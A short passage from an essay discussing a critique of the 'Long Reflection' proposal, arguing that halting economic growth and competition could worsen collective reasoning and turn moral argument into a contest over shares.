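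Waiting might also make people think worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that groups that misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering, and that without this pressure the ideas that spread would be those that are fun to believe or help people win political fights. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. The essay's main example of such decline, modern universities, is contentious, and MacAskill's version of the plan doesn't clearly forbid growth. But a general who sincerely wanted humanity to take its time might still have to let people keep building, trading and competing while they thought.
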